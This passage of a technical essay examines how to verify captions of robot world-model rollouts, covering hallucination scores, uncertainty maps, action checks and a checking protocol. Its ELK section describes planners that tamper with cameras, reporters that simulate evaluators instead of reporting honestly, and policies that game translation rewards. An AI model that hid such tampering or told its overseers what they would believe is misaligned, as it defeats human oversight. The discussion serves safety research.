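Like the captioner, all these checks are limited by what a VLM can recognize. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate network to estimate how far a rollout can be trusted. The network takes eight predicted frames, the robot actions that produced them, the current camera image and the first image of the rollout, and outputs a hallucination score between 0 and 1.

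Training examples came from running the world model on recorded actions and comparing its frames with the real video. The comparison averaged four measures, each scaled from 0 to 1: similarity of image features, depth, motion and image quality. The network's training target was 1 minus this average. The network needs real video only during training, so it can score plans that the robot hasn't carried out.

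The test used 50 short clips from simulated tasks, 18 of which people had labelled as hallucinated. Of the 576 possible pairs of one hallucinated and one clean clip, the network gave the hallucinated clip the higher score in 540, or 93.75%, where guessing gives 50%. The 95% confidence interval is 86% to 99%, so the result is promising despite the small test. The scores put clips in roughly the right order, but a user still has to choose a threshold, and the best one may differ between tasks.

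Image quality alone did worse than guessing, at 31%. The hallucinated clips in this test tended to look better than the clean ones, which is a good reason not to trust frames because they are sharp. Chen and colleagues advise against using image quality to detect hallucination, although it makes up a quarter of their training target.

They used the score to train robot policies. With *R* for the reward from a separate model, *H* for the hallucination score and α for the strength of the penalty, the new reward is:

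*R̂* = (1 − α*H*) × *R*

At α = 0.3, even a rollout with the worst possible score keeps 70% of its reward, so the method reduces the influence of doubtful rollouts without discarding them. After training, average success on three groups of simulated tasks was 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for the same training without the score and 48.7% before training. The score raised success by 8.0 points on one group and 2.6 on another but lowered it by 2.4 on the third, where a stronger penalty helped. On a real robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, three more than the closest competitor, a difference too small to be sure of.

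For captioning, the network would have to do something stricter, such as blocking a narration when the score is above a set threshold. A person would also have to look at the frames to find the error, because a score of 0.8 doesn't show whether the cup vanished or the arm took the wrong path.

### Uncertainty in the prediction

A video model can also estimate its own uncertainty. The simplest way is to repeat the prediction with the same starting image and actions and measure how much the results differ, though this takes more computing time. Another is to train the model on recordings of real outcomes to output a confidence value for each region of each frame. Either method can produce a map that marks, for example, the area around the fingers as uncertain and the table as certain.

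The confidence values are calibrated if regions given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Like conformal calibration, this is an average, so it can look good even when the important region is poorly calibrated. Suppose the contact area covers 1% of the frame, and the model gives it 90% confidence but is right only half the time. If the rest of the frame is perfectly calibrated, the average confidence is off by just 0.4 percentage points. Calibration for a grasp therefore has to use the contact area alone.

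Low uncertainty also doesn't guarantee a correct prediction, because a world model biased towards success may predict the same secure grip every time, even when the grip would fail. Uncertainty maps are better at showing when the model's predictions are split between two futures than when it predicts the wrong one with high confidence.

### Frames against actions

Another check compares the movement in the frames with the movement the robot would make. An inverse dynamics model takes video and outputs the actions that would produce the visible motion. Alzayer and colleagues used one to control a simulated robot from generated video, and the robot moved a mug from a coffee machine to a table in 18 of 20 trials. They didn't use it as a check, but the result shows that generated frames can contain enough detail to recover workable actions, at least after 100 demonstrations of the task. To check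 a rollout, one would compare the recovered actions with those given to the world model or, for a world action model, with those it predicted alongside the frames.

A large difference means that the video shows a movement the robot won't make. This is a danger because such a video can look entirely natural. In the WorldArena tests, the general video generator Veo 3.1 got the highest score for physical interaction, 0.79 out of 1, but scored only 0.12 for following the arm's true path. Ctrl-World, a model built to follow robot actions, scored 0.48 for following the path. Checking only physical plausibility would therefore have ranked Veo 3.1 above Ctrl-World.

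The comparison can't detect a cup floating up beside the gripper, because the arm may still follow its commands perfectly. A program would also have to track the cup and test whether it moves only when the fingers hold it. Running the actions in a simulator can catch more errors, as with the stapler that stayed on the table in *EVO-WAM*, but it requires a simulator of the scene. An inverse dynamics model can also make errors on generated frames, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the rollout is wrong.

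### Frames against reality

Once the robot starts to move, its camera frames can be compared directly with the frames that the world model predicted. In Chen and colleagues' test on the same 50 clips, comparing real and predicted frames by image features ranked 91% of the pairs correctly, and comparing them by depth or motion ranked 89% correctly. These simple measures came close to the trained network, and the test was too small to show a real difference between them.

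The comparison comes too late to prevent the first mistake, and it covers only the plan that the robot carries out. At the cup robot's 15 actions per second, a comparison every eight frames happens about twice a second. If the predicted cup has left the table and the real one hasn't, the robot should stop and discard the rest of the narration. But good and bad predictions look alike while the hand is still approaching, so a match at that stage is weak evidence about the grasp.

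Real recordings can also improve later predictions. Sharma and colleagues collected about 100 recordings for each of four tasks and used them to update their world model. A policy trained further in the updated model closed a real drawer in 95% of attempts, up from 62%.

### A protocol for the cup

The checks can be combined into one procedure, though nobody has tested this synthesis as a whole. Suppose the robot has to serve the cup of water to a guest, and the system has chosen a plan with the narration "the robot lifts the cup by the handle". The procedure determines whether the system passes that sentence on.

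1. Predict the chosen action sequence five times, with new random draws for the uncertain part of the latent state. Keep all five rollouts and count their outcomes. If the decoder is a video generator, decode each rollout more than once to see which details change.
2. Compare the gripper's drawn path with the commanded one. If a reliability network exists for this world model, run it as well.
3. Ask the captioner for observations before any verdict. Give it every frame around the moment of contact, cropped to the gripper, and ask about each camera view separately. Which part of the cup is between the fingers? Is there a gap? Does the cup move before the fingers touch it? Each question should allow the answer "can't tell", and none should mention the guest, the water or the desired grip.
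4. Ask about faults in a separate request that includes neither the outcome nor the earlier answers. Does anything vanish, appear, change shape, jump or move without contact, and in which frames? The captioner should report even faults that wouldn't matter for scoring the policy.
5. Ask for the outcome last, and keep it separate from the answer about faults.
6. Withhold the narration if the checks disagree. Show the frames to a person instead.

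The captioner needs to be tested on control clips with known faults before anyone relies on its answers. These can be real recordings passed through the encoder and decoder so they look like rollouts. In some clips, an editor erases the cup for a few frames, opens a gap between the cup and the fingers, or creates a jump by cutting out frames. The clean clips need harmless edits of similar size, or the captioner might detect the editing instead of the fault. The same clips can be used to test whether warning the captioner that the video is generated does more good than harm.

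If the captioner detects a fault in 29 out of 29 control clips, one can be 95% confident that it detects at least 90% of such faults. With nine out of nine, the lower bound at the same confidence is only about 72%. Testing three types of fault to the 90% standard would therefore take 87 faulty clips and a similar number of clean ones. The test covers only the faults someone thought to include, and it has to be repeated whenever the captioner, the decoder or the task changes.

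The table gives examples of how the results might translate into a decision.

| Answers for the five rollouts | Faults | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Handle grasp in all five | None | Pass on the narration, with "five of five" |
| Handle grasp in three, rim grasp in two | None | Report both futures and ask a person |
| Handle grasp in all five | Cup rises before contact in two | Withhold the narration and show the frames |
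| "Can't tell" in three | None | Withhold the narration and show the frames |

The rule for abstaining must account for false alarms, which add up quickly. If a clean rollout goes through four independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it has about a 19% chance of triggering at least one alarm. A system that withholds the narration after a single alarm in any of five rollouts will therefore withhold it for 64% of plans whose five rollouts are all clean. Requiring alarms in two rollouts lowers this to 23%, but it lets through plans with one faulty rollout in five. The narration should then mention that rollout.

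Real checks aren't independent either. If the same VLM describes the grasp, looks for faults and judges the outcome, it may overlook the same gap three times, so agreement among its answers would be weak evidence that they are correct. The path comparison and the reliability network are worth including even if they are less accurate than the VLM, because they are less likely to fail on the same rollouts.

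Checking one plan takes at least 15 VLM calls, since each of its five rollouts needs three requests. Ten candidate plans would take at least 150, while UPS makes ten. The system can make fewer calls by checking only the plan it has chosen, but it will then have based that choice on unchecked narrations, and may have chosen the plan because of an error in its narration. If the chosen plan fails the check, the system should check the runner-up in full before using it.

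If the robot goes ahead, the real camera images show whether it gripped the handle. Any attempt that contradicts an accepted narration should become a new control clip, so the test gradually includes the errors this system makes.

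## What the text can say about the latent plan

Even if the narration "the robot lifts the cup by the handle" passes every check, a reader could take it to mean several different things. Some of these claims need evidence that neither the caption nor the frames can provide. The table lists five possible claims, roughly from easiest to hardest to support.

| Claim | In the cup example | Evidence needed |
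|---|---|---|
| 1. The frames show X | The decoded frames show fingers on the handle | A person watches the frames |
| 2. The latent states encode X | The predicted states contain a handle grasp, and the decoder didn't make it up | Repeated decoding, and changes to the latent states that move the fingers |
| 3. The model predicts X for these actions | These commands lead to a handle grasp in the model, and commands aimed at the rim don't | Rollouts of different actions from the same start |
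| 4. The agent will take these actions | The arm will carry out this sequence | Knowledge of how the system picks actions, then its logs |
| 5. The agent chose them because of X | If the model had predicted a rim grasp, the agent would have chosen differently | Changes to the prediction that alter the choice |

Even if all five claims are true, the real cup can still slip, because the world model may be wrong. The fourth can be true when the first three are false, since an arm carries out its commands no matter how badly they are described.

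People usually mean the fifth claim when they talk about a robot's reasons. Suppose a planner scores plans only by how close the cup ends up to the guest, and the handle plan leaves it a centimetre closer than any other plan does. The first four claims can then all be true even though the handle had nothing to do with the choice.

In UPS and FOREWARN, a language model chooses among narrations, so the word "handle" affects the choice. But it would have the same effect if the narration were wrong and the world model had predicted a rim grasp.

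### When a rollout is a plan

If a planner searches at decision time and acts on the best rollout, that rollout is its plan. In *Grounded World Model*, for example, the planner imagines 12 motions, starts the best one, and chooses again after 20 steps. A caption of the best rollout therefore describes what the robot is about to do, though anything after the first 20 steps may change.

The predictions also affect the planner's choice. The planner solved 87% of 288 test tasks, but only 9% when the researchers removed the predictor and scored its input directly. But a caption of the chosen rollout would leave out the goal, because the predictor never receives the instruction. The planner uses the instruction only to compare it with each imagined future. The same imagined motion can therefore be chosen under one instruction and rejected under another, and its caption would be the same both times.

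Dreamer uses rollouts only for training, and its trained policy, the actor, picks each action without one. Letting the actor choose actions inside the world model still produces a rollout, which is a forecast of the actor's behaviour. The forecast may be good for the first few actions. After that, the actor's real actions will differ from the forecast if the images it receives differ from the predicted ones.

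The fifth claim is false for any such forecast because the actor never used the forecast. Imagined handle grasps may have earned high predicted rewards during training and so shaped the actor, but a caption of today's rollout isn't evidence that they did.

*World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey by Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), treats decoding as optional and sorts world models by three levels of capability. A plausible model keeps the structure of the scene, a controllable one also predicts how actions change it, and an actionable one measurably improves decisions. The second level corresponds roughly to the third claim in the table. The top level doesn't establish the fifth claim, because that level concerns whether predictions help in general. Dreamer's predictions clearly help, for example, but no single rollout is its reason for acting.

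### World action models that skip the video

A world action model's predicted frames may not be the reason for its actions. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model needs to imagine the future when it acts.

Fast-WAM combines a 5-billion-parameter video generator with a 1-billion-parameter action network. During training, it learns to predict both future frames and actions. The action network can read features of the current image but never the future frames, and the system doesn't generate future frames when the robot acts. The researchers compared it with two versions that do, one generating video and actions together and the other generating the video first. A fourth version had the same design as Fast-WAM but wasn't trained on video prediction. RoboTwin, one of the two simulated benchmarks, has about 50 tasks for two-armed robots.

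| Version | Video at run time | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | None | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint | Generated with the actions | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first | Generated before the actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video training | None | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Learning to predict video helped much more than generating it at run time. On a real towel-folding task, the version without video training succeeded 10% of the time. The video-first version had the highest success rate of the four versions, but it took 810 milliseconds per decision, compared with 190 for Fast-WAM.

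Someone could still run Fast-WAM's video generator and caption the result. The video would show what the model predicts from the current image and the instruction. It couldn't be the reason for the actions, because the action network doesn't receive it, and it wouldn't be a prediction for these particular actions, because the video generator doesn't receive them. Captions of such a video could support the first two claims but not the third or the fifth.

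The three models have similar averages but clearly don't behave alike, so the video may still affect the versions that generate it. On RoboTwin's stapler-pressing task in uncluttered scenes, Fast-WAM succeeded 90% of the time and the other two 52% and 50%. On the task of putting a mouse on a pad, Fast-WAM succeeded 83% of the time and the others 96% and 97%. Some of these differences may come from training the versions separately.

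The benchmarks also resembled the training data. In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026) trained their own copies of Fast-WAM and a video-first model on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings, then tested both in unfamiliar environments. In simulation, Fast-WAM succeeded in 9.2% of trials and the video-first model in 96.7%. On a real robot, the rates were 13.3% and 80%. Each task had only 20 trials per setting, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. On familiar LIBERO tasks, the same two designs had success rates about one percentage point apart.

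The researchers' model, iWAM, does almost as well as the video-first model without producing a picture. In a video generator of this kind, each sample of random noise leads to one future. iWAM's action network reads the generator's internal features after a single step from the noise. During training, the researchers worked backwards from each recorded future to the noise that would produce it, so the features matched the recorded actions. iWAM succeeded in 93.3% of the simulated trials, and a variant reached 85% on the real robot.

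An agent can depend on information about a specific future that never appears as an image. To caption that future, a reader would have to generate it from the same noise sample. In an example from Kapoor and colleagues, a recording shows the gripper closing at the hinge of a pair of tongs. A video generated from fresh noise, with the same starting image and instruction, shows it squeezing the arms instead. A caption of the generated video would describe a grasp that the agent didn't use.

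*Enfold* (Zeng, Xing and colleagues, 2026) separates control from video completely. One encoder summarizes the current scene, an action network takes the summary as input, and a video generator runs only when someone asks for a video. When a person rearranged the scene during a task, both the imagined video and the robot's actions adapted. This is good evidence that the robot wasn't replaying a fixed movement. It doesn't show that the video explains the actions, because both depend on the same scene. The generator also receives the camera images directly, so its video can contain details missing from the summary.

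### Does the content of the video matter?

If the action network takes the generated future as input, researchers can alter that future and see whether the actions change. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with two models in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*. They mixed noise into the predicted latent states, up to equal parts noise and prediction, and in a separate test swapped the order of the two future states.

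The strongest noise changed the predicted actions by less than 1% and had little effect on success. In unfamiliar conditions, swapping the order changed the actions by about 13% to 14% and lowered success by 24% to 32%. On familiar tasks, it changed them by about 2% and lowered success by 6% to 11%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the actions depend mainly on the temporal order of the imagined future and much less on its exact content.

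If that is right, a caption that the robot "takes the handle" may describe a detail with almost no influence on the movement. The test doesn't quite establish this, because a handle grasp could remain recognizable under half-strength noise, and swapping two states changes both their order and what the future contains at each moment. Testing the fifth claim for the cup would require replacing an imagined handle grasp with an equally clear rim grasp.

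The relevant part of the video may also change during a task. *Learning to Use Imagination* (2026) reports that near, middle and distant imagined states affect the actions to different degrees at different stages. A caption of the last frame could therefore describe the state that least affects the actions at the current stage.

### What the frames can't pass on

Even a perfect captioner is limited by the frames. The limit follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. If the text depends on the latent states only through the frames, then:

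*I*(latent states; text) ≤ *I*(latent states; frames)

*I* stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the latent states carry 2 bits by distinguishing four equally likely situations, in which the grip is on the handle or the rim, and the handle is oily or dry. If the decoder always draws the grip correctly but never draws the oil, the frames carry only 1 bit, and no captioner can recover the other from them.

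Decoder and captioner errors further reduce the information the text carries about the latent plan. If the decoder draws the wrong grip 10% of the time, the frames carry only 0.53 bits about the grip. If the captioner then mislabels the grip in 10% of the frames, the text names the right grip 82% of the time but carries only 0.32 bits about it.

Decoding is still useful despite the inequality. The latent states may hold more information than the frames, but a person can't use any of it as 192 numbers. Decoding and captioning lose information but make some of what remains usable.

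A caption can also include details that didn't come from the frames. If the captioner's prompt includes the user's remark that the handle is oily, the text may mention the oil because of the prompt, even if the latent states contain it too. The captioner might draw on general knowledge and add that the robot uses the handle "to keep the water clean", which is a sensible motive for a person but possibly not part of the agent's computation. Running the captioner with the same prompt and unrelated frames can reveal such additions, since anything it still writes about the cup didn't come from the rollout.

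Some parts of a plan have no visual appearance, such as the reward Dreamer's model predicts for grasping a handle. The latent states may also contain facts that the image doesn't show, such as whether there is water in an opaque cup.

Going through pixels can also hurt performance when a machine reads the prediction. In *Grounded World Model*, success on the test tasks was 17% instead of 87% when a video model, DreamDojo, predicted pixels that were then encoded again for scoring. The predictor changed too, so the figures don't show how much of the drop comes from using pixels.

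### When the camera is wrong and the model isn't

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), described the most serious version of this problem before anyone captioned rollouts with VLMs. In its example, a vault protects a diamond, and a learned model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and a search program looks for actions whose predicted video they would rate highly.

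Some actions keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The two predicted videos can look identical. But to predict the second video correctly, the model has to represent the tampering somehow, because the tampering is why the camera will keep showing a diamond. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the model to report such facts.

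The cup robot could face a small version of this. Suppose a plan spills the water and also knocks the outside camera towards a dry part of the table. The model may correctly predict a final image of a dry table, the decoder may draw it perfectly, and the captioner may accurately write "the table is dry", but the reader would still not learn about the spill. A search that favours dry-looking final frames could choose this plan without any intention to deceive.

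The obvious remedy is to train a second output, which Christiano and colleagues call the reporter, to answer questions from the model's internal states. People can supply correct answers in simple situations, where they understand what happened. The hope is that the reporter will also answer correctly in situations they can't judge. Two very different reporters would fit the training answers equally well:

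- The direct translator converts the model's own variables into human terms. The model might represent what is at every point in space, for example, and the translator would look up where the diamond is.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as the answer.

A direct translator reports what the model's latent state represents, while a human simulator predicts what a person would say. The two give the same answers as long as people judge correctly, but their answers differ when a plan fools people. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits them better because it reproduces those mistakes. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, since a powerful search might find plans that fool every camera.

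A captioner that sees only decoded frames has no access to the world model's internal states, so it can't translate the latent plan directly. At best, it describes what a careful viewer would conclude from the video. A better VLM can improve that description, but it is still limited to what can be inferred from the video.

ELK also assumes that the model represents the hidden fact. This is reasonable for tampering that affects the predicted image, but less so for a spill that never affects an image or a reward, because nothing in Dreamer's ordinary training requires the latent states to represent the spill. If they don't, no method of reading them will find it.

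*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts that a good predictor has to model both the world and the camera, and that only some of its internal states influence the predicted observation. But it argues that planning is only one use for such a model, and that other uses may not require access to its latent knowledge. This argument doesn't help with captioned rollouts, because their purpose is to judge plans.

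*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) addresses a narrower problem, detecting tampering, which it argues should be notably easier than eliciting arbitrary knowledge. Failed attempts at tampering can leave evidence. Several measurements may also agree for one reason when the diamond is safe and for another when someone has faked them, and even a single video contains enough separate measurements for this. ARC's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, has the similar goal of distinguishing predictions in which the diamond really stays from those in which it only appears to. For the cup, such a detector could raise an alarm about the turned camera without having to explain what happened.

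Some evidence from language models is encouraging. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) recounts an experiment in which simple classifiers could often read the correct answer from models' middle layers, even though the models had been trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method that targets the reporter's behaviour. It trains a language model with evaluators of varying quality and tells it how good each one is, in the hope that the model will later answer as an ideal evaluator would want.

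*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two results about training on feedback. It defines an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable, and an evaluation simulator as an agent that gives the answer its evaluator would believe.

1. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, then every agent that performs optimally in all conditions is an evaluation simulator.
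2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, unless something in the method favours honest agents over others that perform equally well.

The title overstates the second theorem, which shows only that honesty isn't guaranteed. The theorem doesn't establish how likely a dishonest reporter is or rule out methods that inspect the agent's internal states. The proofs assume that people and the agent describe the world with the same variables, which removes one difficulty of the original problem.

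### Translating the latent states directly

Barker and Leonetti call their translator for Dreamer Somniloquy, or sleep talking. Like FOREWARN's latent reader, it works without any images.

The training descriptions come from the narrator, a rule-based program with access to the simulator's exact state. For each recorded stretch of behaviour, the translator receives the latent states that Dreamer computed from the recorded images and learns to reproduce the narrator's text. Because it translates predicted states only after training, it has little opportunity to learn to correct the world model's mistakes, unlike FOREWARN's reader, which learned to match predicted states with real outcomes.

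Barker and Leonetti first tested Somniloquy in two environments without randomness. Crafter is a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and AI2THOR simulates a realistic kitchen. The translator described a 16-step plan, the agent carried it out, and the narrator described the result. The two texts agreed closely throughout training in Crafter, but less closely and less consistently in AI2THOR.

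BLEU-4 scores agreement from 0 to 1 by counting shared sequences of one to four words. The score can be high even when two captions differ in the detail that matters. "The robot lifts the cup by the handle" and "the robot lifts the cup by the rim" score 0.84. The researchers also tried other measures and found only small differences, but a count of correct facts would be easier to interpret.

For the random setting, they built a grid world with teleporters that send the agent to one of several places. A single translation can't be right or wrong about a random event in advance, so they translated 30 rollouts from each starting state. They then compared how often each destination appeared in the translations with its true probability, using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If two destinations each have a true probability of 50% but appear in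 60% and 40% of the translations, the distance is 0.1.

The researchers say the translations captured the true probabilities "somewhat accurately", but they couldn't determine whether the remaining difference came from the world model or the translator. Even if both were perfect, chance alone would produce some difference with 30 samples. The average distance would be about 0.07 for two equally likely destinations and about 0.13 for four.

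The same uncertainty affects all the results, including the agreements, where two errors may have cancelled out. The tests are therefore stronger evidence that the whole system is useful than that the text matches the latent states, which is the second claim in the table.

Somniloquy can also change the agent it describes. By default, the translator's training signal flows back into the world model and makes its latent states easier to translate. In AI2THOR, this also seemed to improve the agent's performance. Blocking the signal gave similar translations, so someone can inspect an agent without altering it.

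In another experiment, Barker and Leonetti trained policies inside the world model and rewarded them when the translation of a rollout first included a requested result, such as going to the red key. All four policies reached their goals in every real test episode. When translations are used as a reward like this, they help explain the behaviour because they shaped the policy. But the reward also gives the policy an incentive to find latent states that translate into the requested result whether or not the goal is reached, much as the Doom agent found ways to stop imaginary fireballs. That didn't happen in this small grid world, but success there is weak evidence about a harder environment.

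### Captions or a trained translator

Captioning needs no labelled latent states, and a VLM can in principle describe an event that nobody expected. Somniloquy, by contrast, can only use words that its narrator has used, so if the narrator has no phrase for a vanishing cup, the translator has to describe the rollout as something else.

A translator has the advantage when the important fact isn't visible, because its training labels can come from a simulator's true state, which can include water inside an opaque cup or a spill behind a bin. This partly avoids the ELK problem during training, since the labels aren't limited to what a camera shows. Real robots have no simulator state to draw on. Barker and Leonetti suggest that people or VLMs could write the descriptions instead, as a VLM did for DILLO, but the labels would then contain the labeller's mistakes. If a VLM writes "handle" whenever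 the hand hides the grip, a translator can learn to do the same, which Friedl and colleagues would describe as learning to simulate its evaluator.

Captions are probably the better starting point for a new robot if its decoder is decent and the questions are coarse, such as which bin holds the cup. Training a translator seems worth the effort for questions about a grip that the decoder blurs, provided someone can produce reliable labels. Using both would also help, since a translator trained on simulator labels and a captioner trained on ordinary video are less likely to make the same mistake.

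### Tests of what the text describes

The simplest test is to carry out the plan and compare the predicted frames with the real ones. *When to Trust Imagination* (2026) describes a small network that makes this comparison for world action models and determines whether the robot should continue or plan again. A match supports the prediction, and we can confirm from the robot's logs whether it took the planned actions, but neither the match nor the logs show why the agent chose those actions. The comparison also fails in the ELK scenario, because the real camera will show the same dry table as the predicted frames.

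Testing the third claim requires changing the actions. The first edit replaces the commands for the handle with commands for the rim, while the starting image and random draws stay the same, to see whether the narration changes. A second edit should change something that doesn't matter, such as making the approach slightly slower, and the narration should stay the same.

A world model can easily fail this test even when its predictions are accurate. *UWM-JEPA* (2026) explains that a common way of training JEPAs allows this because the target already contains the effects of the action, so the predictor can learn to match it without using the action input. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) attributes a similar weakness to "visual inertia", the model's tendency to continue a scene the way such scenes usually continue. If nearly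 every training recording shows a handle grasp, such a model may predict one whatever the commands are, and the caption will accurately describe a prediction that does not depend on the plan.

The starting scene can also be changed, as *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) did with nine models that generate video from an image. Some generated almost the same video before and after a change that should have altered the outcome. When the videos did change, movements that should have stayed the same often changed too. The best scores for preserving those movements were only about 0.25 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect overlap. These were general video models, so the figures don't carry over directly to world models trained on robot actions.

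Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning*, measured whether a robot's planned grasp follows an object that moves. With *F* for the predicted grasp position, *x* and *x′* for the old and new positions of the object, λ for the distance between them and *u* for the direction of the move, the response is:

*G* = *u* · [*F*(*x′*) − *F*(*x*)] / λ

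A value of 1 means the grasp moves with the object, and 0 means it stays where it was. For one model, the average was 0.885 at the start of a task and 0.063 after 48 actions. If someone moved a cup by 10 centimetres, the planned grasp would shift by almost 9 centimetres at the start but only about 6 millimetres after 48 actions. Park and colleagues trace this to demonstrations with stationary objects. In those demonstrations, the arm's position late in a movement already indicates where the object is, so the model can continue the familiar movement without using the object's new position. A narration that passes such a test at the start of a task should therefore be tested again later in the task.

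Changing the latent states can test the second and fifth claims together. An experimenter could take two rollouts from the same start, one with a handle grasp and one with a rim grasp, and replace the handle rollout's latent states with the rim rollout's while keeping the original commands. If the narration still mentions the handle, the word came from the decoder or the captioner. If it changes to "rim", the text follows the latent states. If the planner then rejects the plan for the guest's cup of water, the predicted states affect its choice.

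The rollouts will differ in more than the grip, for instance in the arm's path, so a single swap can't show that the grip made the difference. Repeating the swap with many pairs that share little except the change of grip would give better evidence. Editing only part of a latent state would be more precise, but it might produce a state unlike any in training, and the decoder's output for such a state means little.

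If the world model's rollouts are random, one narration isn't enough, and even 30, as in the Somniloquy test, leave a fair chance of missing a rare event. If the cup slips in 5% of the model's futures, there is a 21% chance that none of 30 rollouts includes a slip. A 95% chance of seeing at least one slip takes 59 rollouts.
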